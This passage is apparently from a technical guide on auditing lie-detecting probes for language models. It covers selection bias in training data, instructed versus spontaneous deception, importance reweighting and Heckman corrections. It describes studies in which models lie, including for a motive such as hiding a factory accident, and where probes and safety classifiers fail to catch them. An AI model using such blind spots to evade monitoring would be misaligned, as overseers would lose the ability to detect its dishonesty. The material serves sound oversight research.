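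With enough labels from both settings, the auditor can estimate the left-hand side, but the same value could come from a change in the model, which alters m, or from selection, which alters k. A record of selection gives the auditor independent evidence about k. If k is 1 and m reverses the likely label at many of the same activations, no probe that reads only h can be right in both settings, however flexible it is, and the fault lies with the model. Without overlap, the two settings share no activations at which to make this comparison.

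Selected data cannot show whether selection was ignorable, however much there is. *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* (Bareinboim and Tian, 2015) cites a theorem that selected data determine the relation between inputs and labels if and only if the label is independent of selection given the inputs. Suppose 100 replies have nearly identical activations, 50 of them entered the training set, and 40 of those 50 are lies. The other 50 might also contain 40 lies, in which case selection was ignorable and the true share of lies is 80%. Or they might contain none, because a judge passed along every lie and only a few honest replies, and the true share is 40%. The training set and the unlabelled replies look the same in both cases.

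An auditor can address this problem by labelling a random sample of the rejected cases, if the builders kept them. Otherwise, the auditor has to use knowledge of how the cases were selected to argue that the selection was ignorable, or rely on other assumptions, as in Heckman's selection model.

### Contrasting prompts are a selection rule

A probe trained on contrasting prompts can also have these problems, even though its builders create the examples instead of choosing them from a log. Out of all the conversations anyone could have with the model, they include only those with one of two system prompts and a reply from a fixed list of facts. In the default recipe that Natarajan and colleagues tested, S is 1 only for those conversations, and Y is 1 when the prompt asks for a deceptive person.

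This design controls well for content. Each statement appears once under each prompt, so P(Y = 1 | statement, S = 1) = 1/2, and the probe can't infer the label from the reply's wording. But the label depends entirely on the system prompt, so anything else that differs between the two prompts' activations predicts it equally well, a problem known as aliasing. The training set also can't include lies that the model tells for its own reasons, without being instructed to pretend.

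The choice of prompts matters a great deal. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the instruction pair, the training facts and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They tested 57 pairs written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, seven of them about harmless behaviour such as joking or role-play, but only three layers. They also report scoring the sweep on only 150 replies from three datasets. The pair's dominance is still hard to dismiss because it appeared in both models.

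Changing the pair could fix a failing probe. The default probe scored 0.374 on lies from MASK, using a set of about 84 honest and 125 dishonest replies. On a set that size, the scores of a probe that guesses at random have a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.374 is roughly three standard deviations below chance, too far to be explained by luck. A pair that contrasted telling an inconvenient truth with giving a convenient but inaccurate answer raised the score to 0.697 at the same layer of the same model. The researchers picked that pair after seeing the results, but when they chose the best pair on half the data, that pair won in nine of ten random splits.

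That is good evidence that the default pair caused much of the failure. It does not rule out a fault in the model too, because 0.697 is still a poor score and the researchers did not test one probe on both kinds of training data. Builders also can't count on a matching pair to work. On artificial datasets, each devoted to one of 16 types of deception, the matching probe beat the default in 12 cases but ranked among the best three in only eight.

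The two prompts also introduce a labelling rule that may not suit the target. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company, even by leaving things out, and answered a hard question truthfully. The default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may classify truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

The replies in these training sets are also off-policy, meaning that the model being probed did not generate them. According to Checkervarty, Kirch and colleagues (2026) found in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* that the effect of how the replies were generated "varies greatly by behaviour" and is largest for behaviours defined by the intent behind a reply rather than its surface form. Deception is clearly a behaviour of this kind.

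### Lies on instruction and lies without it

The difference between instructed and spontaneous lies is measurable. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a fact and then a question about it. In the instructed set, the system prompt told the model to answer honestly, fabricate or omit. In the spontaneous set, the prompt supplied only a motive to deceive, such as the fines a factory would face if the assistant reported an accident.

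| Training data | AUROC on instructed lies | AUROC on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The probe trained on spontaneous lies worked well in both settings, so a suitable linear probe existed at that site (layer 35, over the reply's tokens). This means the weaker transfer from instructed lies is a fault in the probe. The 0.918 was also the best result among several choices of token, and came from a probe trained on the prompt's last token and applied to the reply.

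Transfer was much worse when the probe had to identify the type of deception. The probe trained on instructed examples correctly classified 99.5% of honest replies in the spontaneous set, but only 39% of omissions and 16% of fabrications. An outdated threshold may explain part of this, since these figures are accuracies, which unlike AUROCs depend on the threshold. The probe trained on spontaneous examples correctly classified 92% of spontaneous fabrications and 77% of spontaneous omissions, and did even better on instructed ones, so the training data again seem to be the cause.

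Luikham's spontaneous set is an example of selection on the label. A judge model, GPT-4.1 Mini, scored every reply from 0 to 3 for each type of deception. Luikham dropped replies in which two types tied for the highest score, and matched the number of honest replies to the number of deceptive ones within each group of scenarios. The test cases went through the same filter, so the scores above are for fairly clear-cut lies, and lies that mix types might be harder to detect.

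The labelling rule also differed between the settings. The judge labelled the spontaneous replies, while the instruction alone determined the labels of the instructed ones. In a hand check of 120 replies, Luikham found that the judge and a human agreed on the presence of fabrication 85% of the time and omission 82% of the time, though the check used a different scale from the filtering. The spontaneous labels are probably noisier. Luikham suggests that this noise may even have helped by making the probe rely less on features peculiar to one setting, but this remains a guess because the study tested only one model.

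### What to write down

Published work seldom sets out its assumptions in one place. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. They want authors to number each assumption, give the evidence for it and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. An auditor can do the same for the four assumptions above, using a record with these fields:

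| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Pool | Where the candidate cases came from, how many there were, and the model version and dates |
| Filters | Every inclusion rule in the order applied, with thresholds and the number of cases before and after, split by label where known |
| Rejected cases | The cases themselves, or a random sample large enough to label later |
| Kind of case | Topic, length, language, prompt template and type of scenario, for rejected cases too |
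| Prompts | The exact wording of every system prompt, including both halves of each contrasting pair and any incentive to lie |
| Source of the reply | Whether the model wrote it, another model wrote it or the builders supplied it, with the generator's name, prompt and sampling settings |
| Labels | Who or what assigned them, the scoring rules, the agreement between labellers, and what the labellers could see that the probe could not |
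| Site | The layer, the tokens kept and dropped, and any rescaling |
| Search | How many prompts, layers and probes the builders tried, and which data they used to pick the winner |

For an existing probe, the auditor may have to reconstruct much of this from code and old files. If the auditor can't recover the filters or what information the labellers had, the record should mark them as unknown, and the auditor should not assume that selection was ignorable.

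## Reweighting examples to split the drop in accuracy

A record of the builders' choices shows which kinds of case the training sample lacks, but not how much of the probe's failure those gaps explain. Reweighting can measure that share. The auditor gives each labelled source example an importance weight so that the weighted sample has the same mix of activations as the target, then compares the probe's error rate on the weighted source with its error rate on the target. If the two rates are close, the different mix of cases accounts for the drop in accuracy.

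Let p(h) be the density of activation h in the source, q(h) its density in the target, and err(h) the probe's error rate at h under the source labels. If the labels at each activation stayed the same, the probe's target error would be

Σ q(h)·err(h) = Σ p(h)·[q(h)/p(h)]·err(h)

The right-hand side is an average over source examples, each weighted by the density ratio w(h) = q(h)/p(h). *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the same identity for any average over examples. The identity requires the source to overlap with the target, because no weight can make up for an activation that never occurs in the source.

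Cortes and colleagues show that when the source is a selected part of the target pool, the density ratio equals P(S = 1)/P(S = 1 | h). In the earlier example, the training set included 300 of 1,000 medical conversations but only 3 of 1,000 legal ones, so each legal conversation counts 100 times as much as a medical one. The three legal conversations represent all 1,000, so a mistake on one of them changes the estimate a great deal.

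### Estimating the weights with a classifier

An auditor can't tabulate densities in thousands of dimensions, but the source-or-target classifier that checks overlap can also estimate the weights. Let a be the target's share of the pooled examples, and π(h) the classifier's estimate of the probability that h came from the target. By Bayes' rule,

q(h)/p(h) = [π(h)/(1 − π(h))] × [(1 − a)/a]

Calculating the weights doesn't require target labels. With 1,000 source activations and 250 target activations, a is 0.2. If the classifier gives an activation equal probabilities of coming from either setting, that activation's weight is 1 × 0.8/0.2 = 4.

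The weights can become enormous even in simple cases. If a coordinate has mean 0 in the source and mean 1 in the target, with Gaussian spread of 1 in both, the density ratio is e^(h − 1/2), which is about 33 at h = 4 and has no upper limit. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target:

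q(h) / [(1 − b)p(h) + b·q(h)]

This ratio cannot exceed 1/b. They then cap it and convert it back to an ordinary density ratio. They prove that the estimates converge on the true ratios as the samples grow. In a small audit, however, the cap reduces the weight of the few source examples that most resemble the target, which are often the ones the auditor cares about.

### Three parts of a drop

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, reweight both settings towards a shared distribution instead of reweighting the source all the way to the target. Its density is

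g(h) ∝ p(h)q(h) / [p(h) + q(h)]

This is high where an activation is common in both settings and zero where either setting lacks it. The method then has five steps:

1. Measure the probe's error rate A on held-out source examples and D on labelled target examples.
2. Train a classifier on the pooled activations to obtain π(h), and record the target's share a.
3. Weight each source example by w_P = π / [(1 − a)π + a(1 − π)] and each target example by w_Q = (1 − π) / [(1 − a)π + a(1 − π)].
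4. In each setting, divide the weighted sum of errors by the sum of the weights. This gives B for the source and C for the target, both over the shared distribution.
5. Split the drop: D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C).

When the two settings contribute equal numbers of examples, w_P is proportional to π and w_Q to 1 − π. A source or target example therefore gets more weight the more it resembles examples from the other setting. w_P is also proportional to the relative ratio above with b = 1/2, so no single weight can grow without bound.

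B − A is the harder-mix term. It is large when the source cases that resemble the target are the ones where the probe already had a high error rate. C − B is the changed-relation term, the rise in error at activations that occur in both settings. D − C is the unfamiliar-activation term, the extra error on activations that are common in the target but rare or missing in the source.

The method works only for measures that average over single examples. AUROC compares pairs of examples, so the auditor needs to use an error rate at a fixed threshold or a loss such as logistic loss instead. An outdated threshold would inflate the terms in the split, which is another reason to check the threshold first. Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the harder-mix and unfamiliar-activation terms is somewhat arbitrary, but they reached similar conclusions with other definitions of the shared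 distribution, such as the smaller of p(h) and q(h).

They tested the method on census data, predicting whether people had jobs, with shifts whose causes they had chosen. The table shows the accuracy lost to each term, in percentage points.

| Cause of the shift | Harder mix | Changed relation | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained in West Virginia without education data, tested in Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
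| Trained only on people aged 25 or under, tested on everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Trained on too many people aged 25 or under, tested on everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The largest term matches the cause every time, and no standard error is above 1.3 points. The remedies worked too. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%, and reweighting the sample that had too many young people raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

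The Maryland result matters most for probes. The researchers built this shift around education, which was not among the model's inputs. People in Maryland tend to have more education, so people with identical inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. A probe can show the same pattern when its site lacks a variable that affects the label.

### Two drops from 5% to 35%

Suppose a probe's error rises from 5% in the source to 35% in the target, and the activations fall into three groups that match three kinds of conversation. The table shows two sets of target results that would both produce this rise.

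| Kind of conversation | Share of source | Share of target | Share of shared distribution | Source error | Target error, case 1 | Target error, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 75% | 15% | 50% | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| Long documents | 25% | 25% | 50% | 14% | 14% | 32% |
| Role-play | 0% | 60% | 0% | – | 50% | 38% |
| Average, own mix | | | | 5% | 35% | 35% |
| Average, shared mix | | | | 8% | 12% | 30% |

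In the shared distribution, short questions have a weight of 0.75 × 0.15/0.90 = 0.125 and long documents have a weight of 0.25 × 0.25/0.50 = 0.125, so each makes up half of it. The 30-point drop then splits as follows.

| Term | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harder mix (B − A) | 8 − 5 = 3 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Changed relation (C − B) | 12 − 8 = 4 | 30 − 8 = 22 |
| Unfamiliar activations (D − C) | 35 − 12 = 23 | 35 − 30 = 5 |

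In case 1 the probe is almost as accurate as before on activations like those it was trained on, and most of the drop comes from role-play. The auditor should label more role-play conversations, add them to the training data, and test whether a retrained probe is accurate in both settings. The result does not rule out a fault in the model, because a model that encoded truth differently during role-play could produce the same numbers.

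In case 2 the probe fails on short questions and long documents whose activations look like the ones it was reading correctly. The probe is only slightly less accurate on role-play than on the rest of the target, so the absence of role-play from the source is unlikely to be the main cause. Either the labels mean something different in the two settings or the same activations now correspond to different answers.

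Ordinary density-ratio weights would have hidden the gap in both cases. Role-play has no source examples to weight, and the other two kinds give a weighted source error of (0.15 × 2 + 0.25 × 14)/0.40 = 9.5%. An auditor using that figure would have expected the same error on the target, but the actual error was 35%.

### What shared activations can establish

A large changed-relation term limits every probe that reads the site, not just the one that failed. Suppose that at some activation 95% of the source examples are lies, but only 40% of the target examples are. A probe has to give the same answer for both sets at that activation. If it answers "lie", it is wrong 5% of the time in the source and 60% in the target. If it answers "honest", it is wrong 95% of the time in the source and 40% in the target. Either way, the two error rates add up to at least 55 points, the change in the share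 of lies.

Averaging this over the shared distribution shows that, for any probe at that site, including a neural network, the source and target errors on shared activations add up to at least the size of the changed-relation term. In case 2 the sum is at least 22 points, so every probe has an error rate of at least 11% on the shared activations in at least one setting. In case 1 the minimum is only 4 points, so a probe could still work well in both. A small term doesn't prove that nothing changed, because a rise in error on one group can cancel a fall on another.

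The floor assumes that the labels are correct and that both settings use the same labelling rule. If the training examples were selected in a way that depended on their labels, the selection can also create a changed-relation term. When it does, the floor applies to the selected training sample, not to the model's behaviour in general.

A change in how often the model lies can have the same effect. If half the source examples are lies but only a tenth of the target examples are, the share of lies at an ambiguous activation falls, even if the activations within each class are distributed as before. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the same loss of performance can come from a shift in the labels that changes the inputs, or from a shift in the inputs that changes the labels. They argue that attributing the loss correctly requires knowing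 how the data arise. For a lie detector, a simple precaution is to make the share of lies the same in both settings before computing the terms.

The classifier that separates source from target also has to detect every difference that a probe could use. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example of what happens otherwise. An input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the label is positive when x₂ is above zero. The coordinates always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. A probe that predicts "positive" when x₁ is below zero is therefore perfect in the source and wrong every time in the target.

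Each coordinate, taken alone, has the same distribution in the two settings, so a linear classifier can't tell source from target and puts π at 0.5 everywhere. The method then treats all the data as shared and assigns the whole 100-point drop to a changed relation. In fact the settings have no inputs in common, and the rule "x₂ above zero" is right in both. A more flexible classifier would have revealed this. (In thousands of dimensions, a flexible classifier brings problems of its own.)

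Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in standard decoder-only transformers, two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same vector at the last token. They found no such collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. If one model produces two identical last-token vectors, the text was almost certainly identical, and conflicting labels point to the labelling or to something outside the text. An audit therefore has to count two activations as "the same" when they are too close for the allowed probes to separate. A linear probe's scores for two activations differ by at most the length of its weight vector w times the distance between them, so it can't score near neighbours very differently unless its weights are large.

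### Why unfamiliar activations settle nothing

When the target's activations don't occur in the source, very different causes look alike. In the table, as in the earlier examples, truth may lie along a direction x, u or v, and a coordinate r may mark the setting.

| What differs in the target | Do the activations overlap? | Can one probe read both settings? |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of conversation, with truth encoded as before | Not for the new kinds | Yes |
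| Truth moves from direction u to direction v | No | Yes, the linear probe u + v |
| Truth reverses along x, and r changes from 0 to 1 | No | No linear probe, but a small neural network can |
| Truth reverses along x, and nothing else differs | Yes | No |

Only the row where the relation is reversed and nothing else differs produces a changed-relation term. In the other rows, the auditor sees target activations unlike any in the source, whether the builders left out some conversations or the model's code changed. The three-way split is not valid if the two settings share no activations.

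Johansson and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their two-coordinate example. Labelled source data and unlabelled target data can't distinguish the rule that is always right in the target from the rule that is always wrong, and more data of the same kind would not help. An auditor in this position needs target labels or an assumption about how the model encodes the property.

### Overlap in the inputs and in the activations

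If the same model reads the same complete texts in both settings, the activations overlap as well as the inputs. But auditors often compare only part of the text, such as the users' questions. Even when the questions match, the activations can be far apart if the system prompts differ or the two settings use different versions of the model.

The relation between activations and labels is also less stable than the relation between texts and labels. Suppose two kinds of reply produce nearly the same activation, and only one kind is a lie. Lies make up 90% of these replies in the source and 20% in the target. Every text keeps its label, and the model processes each text as before, but that activation is now much less likely to indicate a lie. Johansson and colleagues show that a stable relation between inputs and labels generally carries over to a representation only if the representation is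 invertible, meaning that it keeps different inputs distinct. Under the definition used so far, the fault is model-side because no probe at that site separates the two kinds of reply, even though the model itself has not changed.

Some probing research assumes that this problem does not arise. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) concerns classifiers that make predictions through human-named concepts, which they learn from a separate dataset. It assumes that the probability of a concept given an input is the same in both datasets, so that one rule is best for both and the ideal joint probe has negligible error. That may be reasonable for a concept such as "striped", but an auditor needs to find out how large the joint error is.

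*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) gives some reason to doubt the assumption for language models. Its probes predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. They did well when trained and tested on the same kind of task, but lost much of their ability to separate correct from incorrect answers when the training data came from different tasks, especially for long answers. The paper concludes that the relation between hidden states and correctness appears to change. The result also fits a simpler explanation, in which each training set produces a narrow probe and the tasks' hidden states occupy different regions. Probes could do well on each task separately under either explanation, so that success doesn't show which is right.

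Weights that depend only on h also miss any difference that h does not record. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, describe two sources of such differences: facts outside the text, such as who labelled it, and information that is in the text but lost in the representation. They bound the resulting bias in a reweighted loss by the product

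ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

C_Y and C_D measure how much the omitted variables add to predictions of the loss and of the density ratio, and ρ measures how closely those two contributions are correlated. The auditor must assume values for all three. The data determine σ, the error in predicting the loss from h, and ν, which grows as overlap gets worse. With target labels, the auditor can use the bound to calculate how strong the omitted variables would have to be to explain the gap. If they would have to be implausibly strong, another explanation is more likely.

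### Features trained to overlap

Cai and colleagues also applied their method to learned features, which are closer to what a probe reads than census data is. They studied neural networks that classify land use in satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They used each network's penultimate layer in place of h, and they distinguished source from target images with a logistic regression.

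One network had ordinary training. The other used DANN, a method that trains the network to produce features that don't reveal which setting an image came from. The figures are percentage points of accuracy lost, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training method | Harder mix | Changed relation | Unfamiliar features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.82 (0.15) | −0.04 (0.40) | 4.62 (0.15) |
| DANN | 0.25 (0.13) | 5.29 (0.40) | 1.49 (0.13) |

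The total drop in accuracy was similar for both networks, at 7.4 points with ordinary training and 7.0 with DANN. DANN removed most of the drop caused by differences in the features, but the same features then went with different labels in the two periods. Both networks saw the same images with the same labels, so this mismatch came from what information DANN's features kept and discarded.

An auditor who removes the directions that distinguish source from target, to increase overlap, may accidentally make the property unreadable. In the earlier example, a small neural network could read the property, but deleting the coordinate r to make the activations overlap perfectly would leave no probe able to read it.

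### Effective sample size and collapsed weights

Before trusting any weighted error, the auditor should check how many examples it really depends on. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With n equal weights, the ESS is n. If 990 of 1,000 examples have weight 0.1 and the other ten have weight 10, the ESS is about 39. For density-ratio weights, ESS/n is roughly 1/ν², where ν is the overlap quantity in the bound from Lin and colleagues.

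Suppose the auditor in the two cases above has 1,000 held-out source examples and 400 labelled target examples. The shared-distribution weights reduce these to effective sample sizes of 750 and 150, respectively, because role-play gets no weight. If the weights are exact, the changed-relation term in case 2 is 22 points with a standard error of about 4, which is clearly real. In case 1 it is 4 points with a standard error of about 3, which could easily be chance. A bootstrap that retrains the source-or-target classifier on every resample would also capture the uncertainty in the weights.

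In high dimensions, reweighting can leave a very small effective sample even when each coordinate shifts only slightly. If the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, and each one's mean shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, exact density-ratio weights reduce the effective sample size to a fraction e^(−0.01d) of the original in d dimensions. That is 73% with 32 dimensions, 0.05% with 768, and effectively nothing with 8,192.

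D'Amour and colleagues prove a similar result without assuming Gaussian data. If the samples from the two settings are equal in size and every case has at least a 1% chance of belonging to either setting, the means of 8,192 uncorrelated coordinates with equal spread can differ between the settings by no more than about 0.11 standard deviations on average. The limit is looser for real activations because they are correlated.

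In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested four classifiers that flag harmful prompts, estimating density ratios from their internal embeddings with logistic regression and clipping the weights to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four (Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma), the regression separated source from target so completely that every source example got the minimum weight of 0.1.

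The effective sample size (ESS) was then 300 out of 300 because clipping had made all the weights equal. Equal weights normally mean that the two settings match, but here no source example resembled the target. A low ESS means that the estimate depends on a few examples, while a very high one can mean that clipping has hidden a complete mismatch between the settings. The auditor should therefore check the ESS alongside the share of weights at the limits and the source-or-target classifier's accuracy on held-out data. A high ESS is reassuring only if that accuracy is near chance.

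Leong partly repaired the weights with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The aim was to restore coverage, the share of cases whose true label is in the classifier's set of possible answers, to its intended 90%. With 32 dimensions, coverage on real jailbreak prompts rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Because the weights now varied, the ESS fell from 300 to about 20 for Llama Guard and 85 for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128.

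This evidence is encouraging but limited. Leong measured the recovery on only one of the shifts. The source examples in this test were all harmless and the target examples all harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. A good safety classifier should separate those two groups, so some of the collapse probably reflects a real lack of overlap that reducing the dimensions only hides.

A control experiment helps separate the two explanations. Leong randomly split one set of Text-Moderation embeddings into a false source and a false target. The logistic regression told them apart with 94% accuracy on its training data, but its held-out AUROC was 0.53, barely better than chance. About 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum. So having too many dimensions can cause part of a collapse by itself, but a near-total collapse suggests that the source and target also differ. An auditor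 can easily run the same control on source activations.

Reducing dimensions can work well when the shift is moderate. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) compared language models on sets of medical questions. It reduced the question embeddings to six dimensions, estimated a relative density ratio, and reweighted clinical-knowledge questions to resemble college-medicine ones. The reweighted comparisons closely matched those made directly on the college-medicine questions. For a probe, though, the discarded directions may encode the property it is meant to detect. The auditor should check that a probe trained on the reduced activations still works on the source data, and repeat the analysis with several numbers of dimensions.

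### Why a reweighted probe may hardly change

The auditor may also want to retrain the probe on the weighted source examples to see whether a better mix would have prevented the failure. The weights can have almost no effect if a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, which is usual with a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions.

Once logistic regression has found weights w that classify every example correctly, doubling w lowers the loss further. Without a penalty on large weights, w keeps growing, and the examples nearest the boundary come to dominate the loss. The direction of w approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its nearest examples. That boundary depends only on where the examples lie, so making one of them count 100 times as much does not move it.

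Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern beyond linear models. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other, and fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. The weights affected predictions early in training, but the effect had largely gone by the end. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, explained formally why it fades.

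The usual penalty on large weights stops w from growing without limit, which restores some of the effect. The result depends on the penalty's strength, and Byrd and Lipton point out that there is no obvious way to choose a strength that gives the importance weights their proper influence. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found little difference between the boundaries on separable data after 10,000 passes, with or without a penalty. An auditor should try several strengths and report how far the probe's direction moves at each.

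A difference-of-means probe doesn't have this problem, because its direction depends on the class averages and so changes whenever the weights do. That also makes the direction sensitive to wrong weights, and a few examples with very large weights can determine it.

If reweighting leaves a logistic probe unchanged, its failure to improve is not evidence against the model. Measuring the existing probe's weighted error is still valid, but only on source examples held out from its training. A probe that separates its training data makes no errors on that data, so its weighted error there is zero whatever the weights.

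## Selection models and bounds for when selection depends on the label

Importance weights based on activations can't correct a training set if lies were more likely to enter it than honest replies with the same activation. Suppose 500 logged replies have nearly the same activation, and 250 of them are lies. Reviewers label 100 of the 500, mostly ones that drew user complaints, and 78 of the 100 are lies. Giving this activation ten times the weight turns 78 lies and 22 honest replies into 780 and 220, so the weighted share of lies is still 78%, when the true share is 50%.

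Weighting lies and honest replies differently would correct for the selection. A lie had a 78/250 chance of being in the training set and an honest reply had a 22/250 chance, so weighting each reply by the inverse of its chance restores the original 250 of each. But calculating those chances requires the number of lies among the 400 unlabelled replies, which the auditor doesn't know. The auditor can either make assumptions about how the selection worked or report the full range of answers that the missing labels allow.

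### Heckman's correction

The economist James Heckman published the best-known method for this problem in 1979. The classic example is wages, which researchers observe only for people with jobs. Cook, Lee and Newberger (2021) explain in *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* that married women with little education may enter the workforce mainly when they expect unusually good pay. Data on workers alone would then understate the effect of education on wages.

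The model has two equations:

- Selection: S = 1 if γ·v + u > 0, and S = 0 otherwise.
- Outcome: y = f(x) + ε, which the researcher observes only when S = 1.

Here x is the input, and v contains x plus any other recorded variables that affect selection. The errors u and ε stand for unrecorded causes of selection and of the outcome, respectively. Heckman's model assumes both are normal, with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation ρ. If ρ is 0, selection is ignorable. If ρ is positive, something unrecorded makes a case more likely to be selected and also raises its outcome.

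Among selected cases with the same recorded variables, the average outcome is

f(x) + ρσλ(γ·v), where λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The function λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, gives the average value of u among selected cases. It is 0.11 where a case has a 95% chance of selection, 0.80 where the chance is 50%, and 2.06 where it is 5%. With ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the selected sample therefore overstates the outcome by about 0.05, 0.36 and 0.93 at those three points. The error is largest for the cases that were least likely to be selected.

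The usual way to fit the model has two steps:

1. Using every case, selected or not, fit a probit model that predicts S from v. (A probit is like logistic regression but uses the normal curve.) This gives an estimate of γ, and so a value of λ for each case.
2. Using only the selected cases, regress y on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the rest of the regression estimates f(x).

Predictions for new cases use f(x) alone. Winship and Mare (1992) note in *Models for Sample Selection Bias* that the second step's standard errors need special formulas.

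### A variable that affects selection but not the label

The second step has to separate f(x) from λ. If v contains only x, λ is also a function of x, and the regression can separate the two only by λ's curvature. Mai and Wu (2023) point out in *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* that λ is close to a straight line over a wide range. When γ·v is −2, −1, 0 and 1, λ is 2.37, 1.53, 0.80 and 0.29. A linear regression can hardly separate that from the effect of x, and a flexible one can absorb it completely.

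The solution is to find a variable z that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome and is unrelated to the outcome's unrecorded causes. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Groups of cases with the same x but different z then have different values of λ, and we can estimate ρσ from the difference between their average outcomes.

Cook and colleagues report that Heckman's estimator often does surprisingly well in simulations with non-normal errors, as long as z is valid. They also warn against leaving a variable out of the outcome equation just to obtain a z, because the result can be worse than ordinary regression.

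Evidence from real data is less encouraging. Winship and Mare describe studies that compared estimates from closely related methods with the results of randomised trials of job training. The corrected estimates were closer to the trial results than those from ordinary regression, but they were often far off and changed with the variables in the selection equation. The samples were small, so the test was not decisive.

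### Howe's test of weights against the correction

*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (Howe, 2026) compared importance weighting with Heckman's correction on data whose true answer was known. The input x ran from −3 to 3, and the outcome was sin(1.5x) + 0.5x plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The chance of selection fell from about 95% at low x to about 5% at high x. Selection also depended on a random variable z and on an unrecorded error whose correlation with the noise was ρ. Each run began with 2,000 cases, about half of which were selected, and Howe used eight random seeds.

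The methods were ensembles of five neural networks that gave a prediction and a 90% interval. Howe measured coverage, the share of new outcomes that fell inside the interval, where the chance of selection was 30% or less. With ρ = 0.9, the results were:

| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Bias in the average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 64.4% | 0.441 |
| Ensemble with exact importance weights | 43.1% | 0.678 |
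| Ensemble with the two-step correction | 88.9% | 0.002 |

The weights made the results worse even though they used the true selection probabilities given x and z, which no real auditor would have. They emphasized rarely selected cases, whose noise selection had distorted most. The ordinary ensemble did well when ρ was 0, so its failure when ρ was 0.9 came from the unrecorded cause, not from a shortage of data at high x.

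Howe then ran the experiment without z affecting selection. The two-step method covered only 40.3%, with a bias of 0.778. Removing z also made the problem harder, because z had been bringing in some high-x cases with ordinary noise, and the uncorrected ensemble's coverage fell to 28.8%. A version that fits both equations at once still covered 84.7%, but only because its intervals had become very wide. It estimated ρ as 0.14 and had a bias of 0.582, which an auditor who looked only at coverage would have missed.

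Howe drew the errors from the normal distribution that the method assumes, so these results show what the correction can do when its assumptions hold. Howe also imposed a selection rule on real data about California house prices and wine quality. In the under-sampled regions of both datasets, the two-step method had the best-calibrated intervals apart from those of a model trained on all the data, but no method reached 90% coverage. In fits to published AI benchmark scores, where no z was available, 8 of 13 estimates of ρ reached the limit of 1 or −1.

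### Two linked equations for a yes-or-no label

A probe's label is usually binary, so a second probit replaces the outcome equation: Y = 1 if β·x + ε > 0, where ε now has a standard deviation of 1. Let Φ₂(a, b; ρ) be the chance that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ fall below a and b. Each case then contributes one of three probabilities to the likelihood:

- Labelled lie: Φ₂(β·x, γ·v; ρ)
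- Labelled honest reply: Φ₂(−β·x, γ·v; −ρ)
- Unlabelled reply: Φ(−γ·v)

Software chooses β, γ and ρ to maximise the product. In the example of 500 replies, half were lies (β·x = 0) and a fifth entered the training set (γ·v = −0.84). With a correlation of 0.5, 78% of the labelled replies would be lies, so a moderate correlation is enough to cause the whole distortion.

The manual for Stata's *heckprobit*, a command that fits this model, also calls for at least one variable that appears only in the selection equation. The command tests whether ρ is 0 by comparing the joint model's likelihood with that of two separate probits. A failure to reject 0 may be very weak evidence that selection is ignorable. In the manual's example, which has 95 households and an invented selection rule, the estimate of ρ is −0.70 and its 95% interval runs from −0.999 to 0.962.

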